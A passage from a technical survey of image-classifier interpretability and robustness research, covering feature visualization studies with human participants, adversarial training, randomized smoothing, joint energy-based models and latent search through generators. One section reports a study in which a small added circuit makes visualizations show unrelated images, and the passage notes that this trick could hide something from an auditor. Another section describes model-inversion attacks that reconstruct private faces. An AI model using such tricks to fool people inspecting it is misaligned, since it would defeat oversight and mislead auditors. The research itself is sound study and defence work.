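*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images are informative. Participants saw reference images that activate one channel of an image classifier very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, ten participants were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With real photographs as references, they were right 92 percent of the time and answered faster. In a second experiment with 23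 participants, the figures were 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with clear visualizations gave only a small, statistically insignificant improvement.

Photographs might have had an unfair advantage, since the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network handles natural inputs. Their test pictures came from the extremes of each channel's range, so even the 82 percent is closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

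Olah and colleagues had claimed a different advantage for synthetic images, that they separate what causes an activation from what only accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, usually include the rest of the dog. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by showing participants two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asking which would activate the channel more. Participants were right about 67 percent of the time with synthetic images as a reference, about as often with photographs, and 60 percent of the time with no reference images.

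Fel and colleagues thought feature visualizations had done worse than photographs because they lacked realism and were used in isolation. They repeated the patch test with 174 people on three networks. MACO images improved people's predictions, while images from the older Fourier method did not help significantly more than showing no visualization. The study did not test photographs, so it does not show whether MACO images help people as much as photographs do.

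### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can be completely unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They altered a trained network by adding a small circuit, which distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during feature visualization with 99.49 percent accuracy. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during visualization it responds to something else, so the search produces a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from an auditor.

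A milder version of the problem appears even in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that a category's visualization produced in each layer of an ordinary network with those produced by photographs from the same category. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization was no more similar to those photographs than photographs of unrelated categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third, so the visualization and the photographs may get high final scores for different reasons.

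They also proved that one can infer little about a function's other values from where it is highest and lowest. For example, $x^{10}$ and $x^{1/10}$ both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Similar results hold for neural networks in general, so no method of reading the two extreme images can guarantee good predictions for other inputs. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, and people in the earlier experiments did predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that visualizations are useful for exploration but advised against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommended always combining them with other methods, including real examples.

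They saw two ways forward, to build networks with a more restricted structure or to abandon activation maximization. VITAL abandons activation maximization. Its images should resemble photographs in the layers it matches, because it optimizes for that resemblance. Passing the layer-by-layer comparison in those layers would therefore be much weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that had never used those activations.

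## Why robust classifiers yield recognizable images

Penalties, random shifts and fixed Fourier magnitudes all leave the classifier unchanged. Another approach is to retrain the classifier so that plain gradient ascent on pixels produces recognizable images. Researchers came across this effect while working on a security problem, how to train classifiers whose answers would not change under tiny perturbations of the input. They found that people could make sense of these classifiers' gradients.

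### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$, a measure of classification error, low on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

In practice, training alternates between the two halves of this problem. For each training picture, it first takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the loss, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. This is usually called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the loss. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed picture its original label. The allowed set normally contains every change up to a fixed size, called the radius. An L2 radius limits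 the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). An L∞ radius limits the change in each pixel value separately.

The earlier example with two directions shows what this does to the gradient. Let the score be $s = au + bv$, where a positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat". Dogs have $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, and cats have the opposite values. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2, the lowest score a dog can end up with, for positive $a$ and $b$, is

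$$a(1 - 0.2) + b(0.1 - 0.2) = 0.8a - 0.1b.$$

The original slopes, $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, give a worst-case score of $-0.2$, so the attacker can make the classifier label the dog a cat. Raising $b$ only lowers the worst-case score, so adversarial training pushes $b$ toward zero, even though $v$ is accurate evidence in every unperturbed picture. If $v$ were exactly zero in all pictures, ordinary training would not change $b$, but adversarial training would still reduce it, because the attacker could lower the score by $0.2b$. Adversarial training therefore removes the slope whether it is left over from the starting weights or reflects a useful but fragile feature. Once $b$ is zero, the gradient is $(a, 0)$, and gradient ascent makes the dog more dog-like without leaving the data manifold.

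Discarding $v$ also discards information. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how much accuracy this can lose in an artificial task with one strong feature, which agrees with the label 95 percent of the time, and many very weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+0.04$ or $-0.04$, depending on the label. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.08 reverses the sign of the average, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. Adversarial training produces a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time, with or without the attack.

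Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on their task, any classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. The proof depends on how they constructed the data, so it doesn't establish that the same trade-off holds for photographs. But in their experiments on real data, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell as they trained against stronger attacks.

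### The first images

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the picture. They then started from a test picture and searched for the change that most increased the loss, allowing a much larger change than in training. In one ImageNet experiment, the L2 radius was 1 in training and 40 in the search. With standard networks, the search produced noisy versions of the original, while with robust ones it produced pictures that often looked like members of another category.

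These lengths assume pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 1, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, moves each value by less than one step out of 255, and a change of length 40 moves each by about 26 steps. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay on adversarial examples, gives the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures as about 130. A search with a limit of 40 can therefore change what a picture shows. Tsipras and colleagues could not have trained at that radius, because the network would have had to keep labeling a picture as a dog after the search had turned it into a cat.

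Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet with an L2 radius of 3. To generate an image of a given category, they drew a blurry random starting image with roughly the colours and layout of that category, then took 60 gradient steps within a distance of 40 of the starting image, without a roughness penalty or a generator. The randomly selected samples they displayed were diverse and recognizable. The same classifier could also fill in missing patches and turn sketches into more realistic pictures. Part of the result comes from the starting image, however, since it already contains statistics from real photographs of the category.

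Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures did well on one standard measure of image quality and poorly on another. The Inception Score is higher when a separate, standard classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many categories. Their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading generator. On FID, which measures distance from real photographs, they did much worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attribute the discrepancy to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so they can raise the scoring network's confidence without looking more like photographs, which makes the high Inception Score weak evidence of realism.

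A network trained at radius 3 still has useful gradients at a distance of 40, possibly because training flattens the off-manifold slopes around every training picture. A search that stays close to the manifold keeps passing near other training pictures, where the slopes are also flat. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, and a search that moves far from all the training pictures may no longer have useful gradients.

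### The same effect from random noise

The effect might have been peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x + n)\,].$$

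Here $f$ is the underlying network, $n is random noise and $\sigma$ is its strength. Unlike adversarial training of a large network, smoothing mathematically guarantees that the prediction cannot change within a certain L2 distance of $x$ if the top category is far enough ahead of the second. The average is over infinitely many noisy copies of $x$, so a program has to estimate it from a sample.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with $\sigma = 0.5$ and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Gradient ascent again produced pictures that resembled the target category, though often without overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Strong noise tended to produce a single object, while weak noise produced scattered fragments.

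Averaging cancels fine ripples in the score, but it leaves a steady slope unchanged, because the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The training of the underlying network therefore matters, and in the main experiments Kaur and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. For a linear score $w \cdot x$ with squared error, the effect of such training is easy to calculate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot (x+n) - y)^2\right] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

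The noise penalizes the slope in every direction. A slope of 10 along an empty direction adds $100\sigma^2$ to the penalty without improving accuracy, so training removes it. Two very different methods therefore both reduce the gradient along empty directions.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, built a general explanation on this idea. They compared how much a classifier's output changes under random noise $n$ with how much it changes under the part of the noise that points off the manifold, $n_{\text{off}}$:

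$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + n_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + n) - f(x))^2\right]}.$$

A classifier with a small $\rho$ is off-manifold robust, meaning that off-manifold noise accounts for little of the change in its output. For very small noise, the output changes in proportion to the gradient, so $\rho$ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. In the example, the original gradient is $(1, 10)$, so $\rho$ is $100/101$, or about 99 percent. If training reduced the second slope to 0.1, $\rho$ would fall to about 1 percent.

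This result shows that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are two descriptions of one property, so it cannot by itself explain why robust training produces either. The common training methods penalize sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues argued that the unequal effect comes from the rest of the objective. With a penalty on the size of the gradient, the total is

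$$L + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2.$$

Reducing the on-manifold slope raises the loss because it makes the categories harder to tell apart, but reducing the off-manifold slope has no such effect. For linear models with this kind of penalty, the weights provably end up entirely within the span of the data. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues presented experiments but no proof.

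They also refined the idea of the manifold. The background in a picture of a dog can vary realistically, but if it is unrelated to the label, the best possible classifier ignores it. They proved that the gradients of such a classifier lie only along the variations that carry information about the label, which they called the signal manifold. To test this, they added an uninformative letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than in a standard network.

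### Too little robustness and too much

To measure alignment without relying on visual impressions, Srinivas and colleagues compared each classifier's gradients with those of a generative model. The score function of a distribution, usually just called the score in this literature, is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which pictures become more probable fastest. (It is unrelated to the classifier's score $s(x)$.) A diffusion model provides an estimate of it. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's guess at the clean version of a noisy picture $x$, then

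$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

If a pixel has the value 0.7, the model's prediction is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the entry for that pixel is $-0.8$, so darkening it makes the picture more probable. Srinivas and colleagues took the version for pictures of one category, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, and measured its visual similarity to the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which is based on a neural network's activations and tracks human judgements of similarity well.

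They trained many CIFAR-10 networks at increasing levels of robustness, using adversarial training, smoothing and gradient penalties. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and their gradients did not resemble the score. As training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell, on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, and the gradients became more similar to the score. Beyond a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the similarity to the score declined. Each training method showed this pattern, and the decline at excessive levels also appeared on a small version of ImageNet.

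The two-direction example has the same three stages. If the attacker may change each coordinate by less than 0.1, the classifier keeps $v$ because it is still useful in the worst case. Between 0.1 and 1, the classifier keeps $u$ and drops $v$. Above 1, the attacker can also reverse $u$, so the classifier drops it too, leaving no slope. More robustness therefore helps only until it starts to remove the differences that people use.

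Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged that the score is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier. The score for dog pictures also contains information about typical backgrounds, which an ideal classifier might ignore. A decline in similarity to the score is therefore weaker evidence than a decline in similarity to the ideal classifier's gradient would be, although here the gradients also looked worse.

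### A classifier as an energy function

There is a more direct reason to expect a link between a classifier's gradients and the probability of pictures. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) showed that the logits $f_y(x)$ of any classifier also define a probability for each picture and label together:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}.$$

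$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible pictures, but it does not affect the gradient. The energy of a picture is $E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$, and low energy corresponds to high probability. Dividing the first formula by the second gives back the usual softmax classifier.

In this reading, the common shift $g(x)$ that softmax ignores becomes meaningful. Raising every logit by 50 leaves the category probabilities unchanged but makes the picture $e^{50}$ times as probable. Standard training never constrains the shift, so the density hidden in a standard classifier need not have anything to do with real pictures. A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a classifier trained to get this density right too. Its objective is

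$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x),$$

where the first term is ordinary classification. In a JEM that has learned its task well, gradient ascent on the "dog" logit is ascent on the log-probability of dog pictures, because $\log p(x \mid y)$ differs from $f_y(x)$ only by terms that do not depend on $x$.

Raising $\log p(x)$ means lowering the energy of training pictures and raising the energy of pictures that the model itself considers probable. To find the latter, training runs a search on the pixels,

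$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\omega$ is fresh random noise. The noise makes the search produce typical samples instead of only climbing to the most probable picture. If the search finds static with low energy, the next update raises the energy of that static. This resembles the attempt by Nguyen and colleagues to retrain a classifier on its own fooling images, except that it happens continually during training.

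Like JEM training, adversarial training searches over pixels before each update, but it looks for errors near a real image and has no term for $p(x)$. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes both methods with an energy function that should be low for training data and high for adversarial images. Adversarial training does not enforce this directly, because its loss does not constrain a shift common to all logits. The energy interpretation therefore explains why we should expect aligned gradients in a JEM, but it is closer to an analogy for an ordinary robust classifier.

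JEMs have been hard to train. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that the inventors of JEMs considered instability the most significant flaw. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the original method takes about 20 search steps for each update. Later versions are more stable and need less computation, but they either keep the search or replace it with a trained generator. Researchers have reported that joint training improves robustness, though almost entirely on images.

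In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) used JEMs to test which balance of classification and density modelling makes a network most like human vision. They trained 11 versions of one architecture, from pure classification to pure density modelling, and compared them with people on six benchmarks. These included judging which of two distorted patches looks more like the original and classifying objects whose shape and texture conflict. On every benchmark, a mixture was more human-like than either pure version, and the best mixture was often near the middle of the range. The benchmarks compare responses to existing pictures, so they give only indirect evidence about what gradient ascent would produce.

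### Whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust

If robust training produces aligned gradients, it is natural to ask whether the reverse also holds. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed pictures. They added a term to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

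$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{k} \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g(x, k)\right)\right].$$

For each category $k$, the term is smallest when the gradient of that category's logit points in the same direction as a target $g(x, k)$, regardless of the gradient's length.

Ganz and colleagues tried several targets. A simple one is the direction from the current picture to a single, arbitrarily chosen picture of category $k$, and another is the direction to the average of all pictures in that category. The most principled comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

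$$\nabla_x \log p(k \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid k) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

so subtracting the model's general score from its score for category $k$ gives an estimate of the gradient an ideal classifier would have. The subtraction removes whatever makes a picture more probable regardless of its category.

They then tested each classifier with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

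| Training | Ordinary pictures | L2 attack, radius 0.5 | L∞ attack, 8 steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one picture per category | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to category averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to diffusion-model gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

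Aligning the gradients raised accuracy under attack from zero to nearly the level of adversarial training, at least for L2 attacks. With a vision transformer, diffusion-model gradients gave 61.0 percent accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with 43.0 percent for adversarial training. Part of that advantage arises because adversarial training works poorly for transformers trained from scratch on small datasets.

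Attack strength matters here because the method manipulates gradients, and most attacks follow gradients. A defence can appear robust merely because its gradients have become useless to the attacker. AutoAttack partly guards against this error because one of its components uses no gradients. Accuracy also fell under larger perturbations, as one would expect from real robustness. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the L2 radius to 1, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 30.4 percent, and at 16 steps in the L∞ test it fell to 1.9 percent. Still, AutoAttack is a fixed collection, and an attack designed for this particular loss might find errors that it misses, so the figures are upper limits on the true robustness. They support the claim that alignment produces substantial robustness more firmly than the claim that it matches adversarial training.

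A second doubt is how much perceptual alignment itself contributes. The direction toward one arbitrary picture of a cat is only a crude guide to making an image look more like a cat, yet it produced most of the gain. For a linear classifier, the gradient's direction alone determines the distance to the nearest change of label, so any target that consistently points from one category to another and avoids empty directions should help. On the other hand, the diffusion-model gradients worked better than the crude ones, and increasing $\lambda$ improved both the images and the robustness. The experiments thus support a link between robustness and on-manifold gradients, of which human-like gradients may be only one kind.

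### Tests on people

For several years, most of the evidence that robust classifiers resemble human vision consisted of pictures in papers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of robustness research, noted that nobody had yet studied the question in depth with human subjects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) did so with online participants, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The pictures were photographs perturbed using either a standard network or one of three robust networks, trained at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

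The perturbations had a length of at most 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Random perturbations of that size do not affect people's answers, and those from the standard network had little effect. With perturbations from the network trained at radius 3, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

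An intermediate training radius worked best here too. Perturbations from the network trained at radius 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, and perturbations of a given size from the network trained at 10 also disrupted their answers less. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the network did for the same amount of disruption.

These results show that the gradients of a robust network point toward changes that people notice and interpret in the intended way, but not that the final pictures look natural. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise, people chose the intended category 70 percent of the time, more often than with photographs as the starting point, but the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. Participants had to choose one of nine animals, so a faint suggestion of a turtle could be enough for them to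 choose "turtle".

### What robust training does not cover

A robust classifier resists only the kind of change it was trained for. In Ganz and colleagues' tests, the network trained against L2 changes of length 0.5 was right 60.8 percent of the time at that length but only 18.8 percent at twice that length. It also did poorly against L∞ changes of 8/255. Those changes differed from the training changes in size as well as type, because moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the training length.

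The loss of ordinary accuracy can be large. The network that produced Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures classified only 45 percent of test photographs correctly. A classifier evidently does not have to be very accurate to have gradients that people can interpret.

Robust training also cannot correct a misleading association that is itself robust. Santurkar and colleagues trained an L∞-robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then used it to turn images of one into the other. The classifier had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, so the search did not reliably turn zebras into horses. An L2-robust classifier trained on the same images worked much better. Changes to the sky are visible and small perturbations cannot hide them, so robust training does not stop a classifier from relying on them, and natural-looking errors like this need separate treatment.

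*Ironing Out the Squiggles* connects these findings to a 2018 disagreement about learned scores in advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected that learned functions would always contain "weird squiggles", inputs the function gets wrong and a powerful search could find, and he did not think more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. The essay treats the results of Gaziv and colleagues as inconclusive evidence for Christiano's view.

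A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every perturbed input, both of which image researchers take for granted. They can assume that a picture of a dog still shows a dog after any perturbation within a small radius. A score meant to evaluate unfamiliar plans has no such radius, so people would have to judge each new case, and their judgements may be open to the same kind of attack. The experiments on people give this objection some support. They show that robust networks have come closer to human perception, but following human perception is enough only when people can tell whether the result is good.

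### Robust models as components

Recent work also uses robust networks as parts of other systems. The robust network supplies the gradient in the studies mentioned earlier on robust CLIP models and on steering image generators.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network to measure distance instead. They aim to explain a standard classifier's decision by finding a similar picture that it would classify differently. The result depends heavily on how similarity is defined. If it means a small change in pixel values, the search can return the same picture with an imperceptible perturbation, which explains nothing. Zaher and colleagues measure the change in the robust network's internal activations, so the search gains little from a perturbation that only the standard classifier responds to. They also restrict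 the search to pictures that a StyleGAN generator can produce, because a good distance measure does not by itself keep the search near the data manifold.

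## How search through a generator's latents filters the gradient

Adversarial training removes the off-manifold slope from the classifier. Another option is to leave a standard classifier unchanged, put a generator in front of it, and search over latents instead of pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with CaffeNet in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). CaffeNet labels certain static as a bell pepper, but their search produced recognizable candles, bananas and table lamps.

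Their generator reconstructs a photograph from the activations it causes in a late layer of CaffeNet, so each latent stands for one activation. With both networks fixed, the search maximized

$$s(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ was 0.005. It also kept every latent between zero and an upper limit based on the activations that photographs cause. This limit improved the images substantially, because a generator may not produce natural images from latents unlike those in its training. The choice of layer mattered too. Latents from earlier layers each control a small patch of the image, and searching over them tended to produce repeated fragments instead of a whole object.

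Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best images, so their examples show the method at its best. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. The method also handled human and animal faces poorly when the researchers used it to visualize neurons inside the network.

To find out whether the images reflected the classifier or only the generator, they trained three new classifiers. Each learned 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones, made by shuffling the quarters of the photographs, swapping their colour channels or blurring them. The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, yet the images for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail. The classifier had therefore supplied much of the content. This generator can also produce images unlike any photograph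 in its training data, so it does not strictly confine the search to natural images.

### The generator's Jacobian

The generator's Jacobian $J$ is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per latent. Each column lists how fast every pixel value changes as that latent increases. Let $g = \nabla_x s$ be the gradient on the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient on the latents is

$$\nabla_z s = J^\top g.$$

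A step of gradient ascent changes the latents by $\epsilon J^\top g$. For a small step, the generator turns this into a change in the image of

$$\Delta x \approx \epsilon\, J J^\top g.$$

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* to explain why latent search works even when the pixel gradient looks like noise. If part of $g$ is perpendicular to every column of $J$, then $J^\top$ maps that part to zero, so it has no effect on the image. A generator with 512 latents can change an image in at most 512 independent directions at any point, whereas a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528, so most of the noise in the pixel gradient cannot affect the image.

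The formula resembles an orthogonal projection, which would keep the part of $g$ within the generator's directions and delete the rest. But $JJ^\top$ also reweights what it keeps. One can always choose perpendicular directions $e_i$ of length 1 in pixel space, each with a strength $w_i$ that measures how far the image moves for a unit change in the latents, such that

$$J J^\top g = \sum_i w_i^2\, (e_i \cdot g)\, e_i.$$

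Searching through a generator's latents weights each reachable direction by the square of its strength, whereas a projection would give them all a weight of 1. The squaring arises for the same reason as in the Fourier basis of Olah and colleagues. Unlike their weights, which were set by hand and left every image reachable, a generator's weights are learned, and they are zero for most directions.

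### How a small leak can dominate the score

In the earlier example, the score was $u + 10v$, where $u$ measured movement along the data manifold and $v$ measured movement off it. Suppose a generator has two latents, with $u = z_1$ and $v = \delta z_2$. A perfect generator would have $\delta = 0$. The larger $\delta$ is, the further a given change in $z_2$ moves the output off the manifold.

The latent gradient is $(1, 10\delta)$, so the image moves by $\epsilon(1, 10\delta^2)$. The score then rises by $\epsilon(1 + 100\delta^2)$, where the second term comes from $v$.

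| Leak $\delta$ | Movement in $v$ per unit of $u$ | Share of score gain from $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as pixel search) | 10 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% |

At $\delta = 0.2$, the image moves two and a half times as far along $u$ as along $v$. It would mainly look more dog-like, even though four fifths of the rise in its score would come from the movement along $v$.

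Changing the classifier matters as much as changing the generator. If the slopes along $u$ and $v$ are $a$ and $b$, the share from $v$ is

$$\frac{b^2\delta^2}{a^2 + b^2\delta^2}.$$

With a slope of 100, a leak of 0.01 gives $v$ half the gain, compared with 1 percent at a slope of 10. With a slope of 1, even a leak of 0.2 gives $v$ only 4 percent. A generator that works well with one classifier may therefore fail with another that is more sensitive to its leaks.

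This might explain why, when Nguyen and colleagues used their CaffeNet generator to visualize GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are more accurate classifiers than CaffeNet, the images got worse as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's. But they also suspected that gradients pass less well through deeper networks, and they did not measure any leaks.

The percentages assume plain gradient ascent. Adam, a common optimizer, gives each latent a step of roughly the same size, so the image would move by $\delta$ along $v$ for each unit it moves along $u$. The share from $v$ would then be 9 percent at $\delta = 0.01$ and 67 percent at $\delta = 0.2$. With either optimizer, the filter affects the direction of each step but does not limit how far a long search can go.

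### Measuring the gradient of real classifiers

Peng and colleagues studied latent search in model inversion. An attacker has a face-recognition network but not the private photographs it was trained on, and wants to know what one of the people in them looks like. The attacker takes a GAN trained on public pictures of other people and searches its latents for a face that the network classifies as the target person. To test whether the reconstruction resembles that person, Peng and colleagues use a separate classifier trained on the same private photographs.

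To compare the pixel gradient with the directions the generator can produce, Peng and colleagues defined an alignment score,

$$\cos \phi = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $P$ is a true orthogonal projection onto those directions. It is 1 if the whole gradient lies along the generator's manifold and 0 if none of it does. Even a random vector scores above zero. Its squared length spreads about evenly over all $d$ pixel directions, of which the generator can produce $k$, so its expected score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. This baseline is 0.090 for a generator with 100 latents and 64 by 64 images, and 0.058 for a StyleGAN with 512 latents and 224 by 224 images.

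With both generators, the gradients of standard classifiers had alignment scores only slightly above the baseline. A score of 0.058 means that 0.3 percent of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold. Alignment stayed low throughout the search, while the classifier's confidence in the target person rose steadily. The small part of the gradient that passes through the generator is evidently enough to raise that confidence.

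Their measurements also help to answer whether real classifiers are steeper off the manifold, which the two-direction example left open. For one face recognizer with 96.5 percent accuracy, Peng and colleagues estimated the manifold with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which gave 256 directions out of 12,288. The recognizer's alignment score on training photographs was 0.175, compared with a baseline of about 0.144. These figures imply that the slope was, on average, about 1.2 times as steep along the manifold as off it. Off-manifold directions still accounted for 97 percent of the gradient's squared length, because there were 47 times as many of them. Some individual off-manifold directions may also be very steep, even though the average is not.

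### Whether better alignment helps the search

Peng and colleagues hypothesized that classifiers with better-aligned gradients would be easier to invert. They fine-tuned the same face recognizer with an extra term that rewards a high alignment score, saved three versions during training, and attacked each with the same method.

| Face recognizer | Alignment score | Accuracy on photographs | Reconstructions judged correct |
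|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Version A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Version B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Version C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

They took this as support for the hypothesis and attributed the drop for version C to its lower accuracy. The support is fairly weak because the gain from the standard version to version B is under three percentage points and each figure comes from a single attack. A second architecture showed a similar rise and fall. The pattern also resembles Srinivas and colleagues' finding that robust training improves gradients only up to a point.

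Averaging the gradient over altered copies of the image had a larger effect. At each step, Peng and colleagues made 50 copies, either by adding random noise or by randomly cropping, flipping and slightly rotating the image. They added this to the attack from *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022), which already used random crops because a generator alone does not prevent misleading images that score close to 1.0. In tests with three classifiers and two sets of private photographs, adding noise raised the success rate by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points, while the crops, flips and rotations raised it by 5.2 to 12.7 points. The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long.

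The results were less consistent with 64 by 64 images. Adding noise lowered the success rate in five of ten comparisons, usually by about a point, and raised it by 16 points in another. The geometric changes helped in seven of ten. Peng and colleagues suggested that some low-resolution attacks produce such poor images that altering them further makes the gradients less useful.

They explained the gains as the result of averaging away the off-manifold part of the gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because $J^\top$ already removes everything perpendicular to the generator's directions:

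$$J^\top g = J^\top P g.$$

If averaging changed only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the generator's directions, the alignment score would rise but the search would take exactly the same steps. A higher alignment score alone therefore doesn't show that a gradient has become more useful to the search. To improve the attack, averaging must change $Pg$, the part within the generator's directions. It could do this by cancelling patterns that the generator can produce but that raise the classifier's score only in one exact position, like the checkerboard in the earlier discussion of random shifts.

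### Weighing the score against a generative model

A generator imposes a hard constraint, since no score is high enough to make the search reach an image that the generator cannot produce. A soft constraint instead adds the classifier's log-probability for a category $y$ to the log-probability of the image:

$$\log p(x) + s \log p(y \mid x).$$

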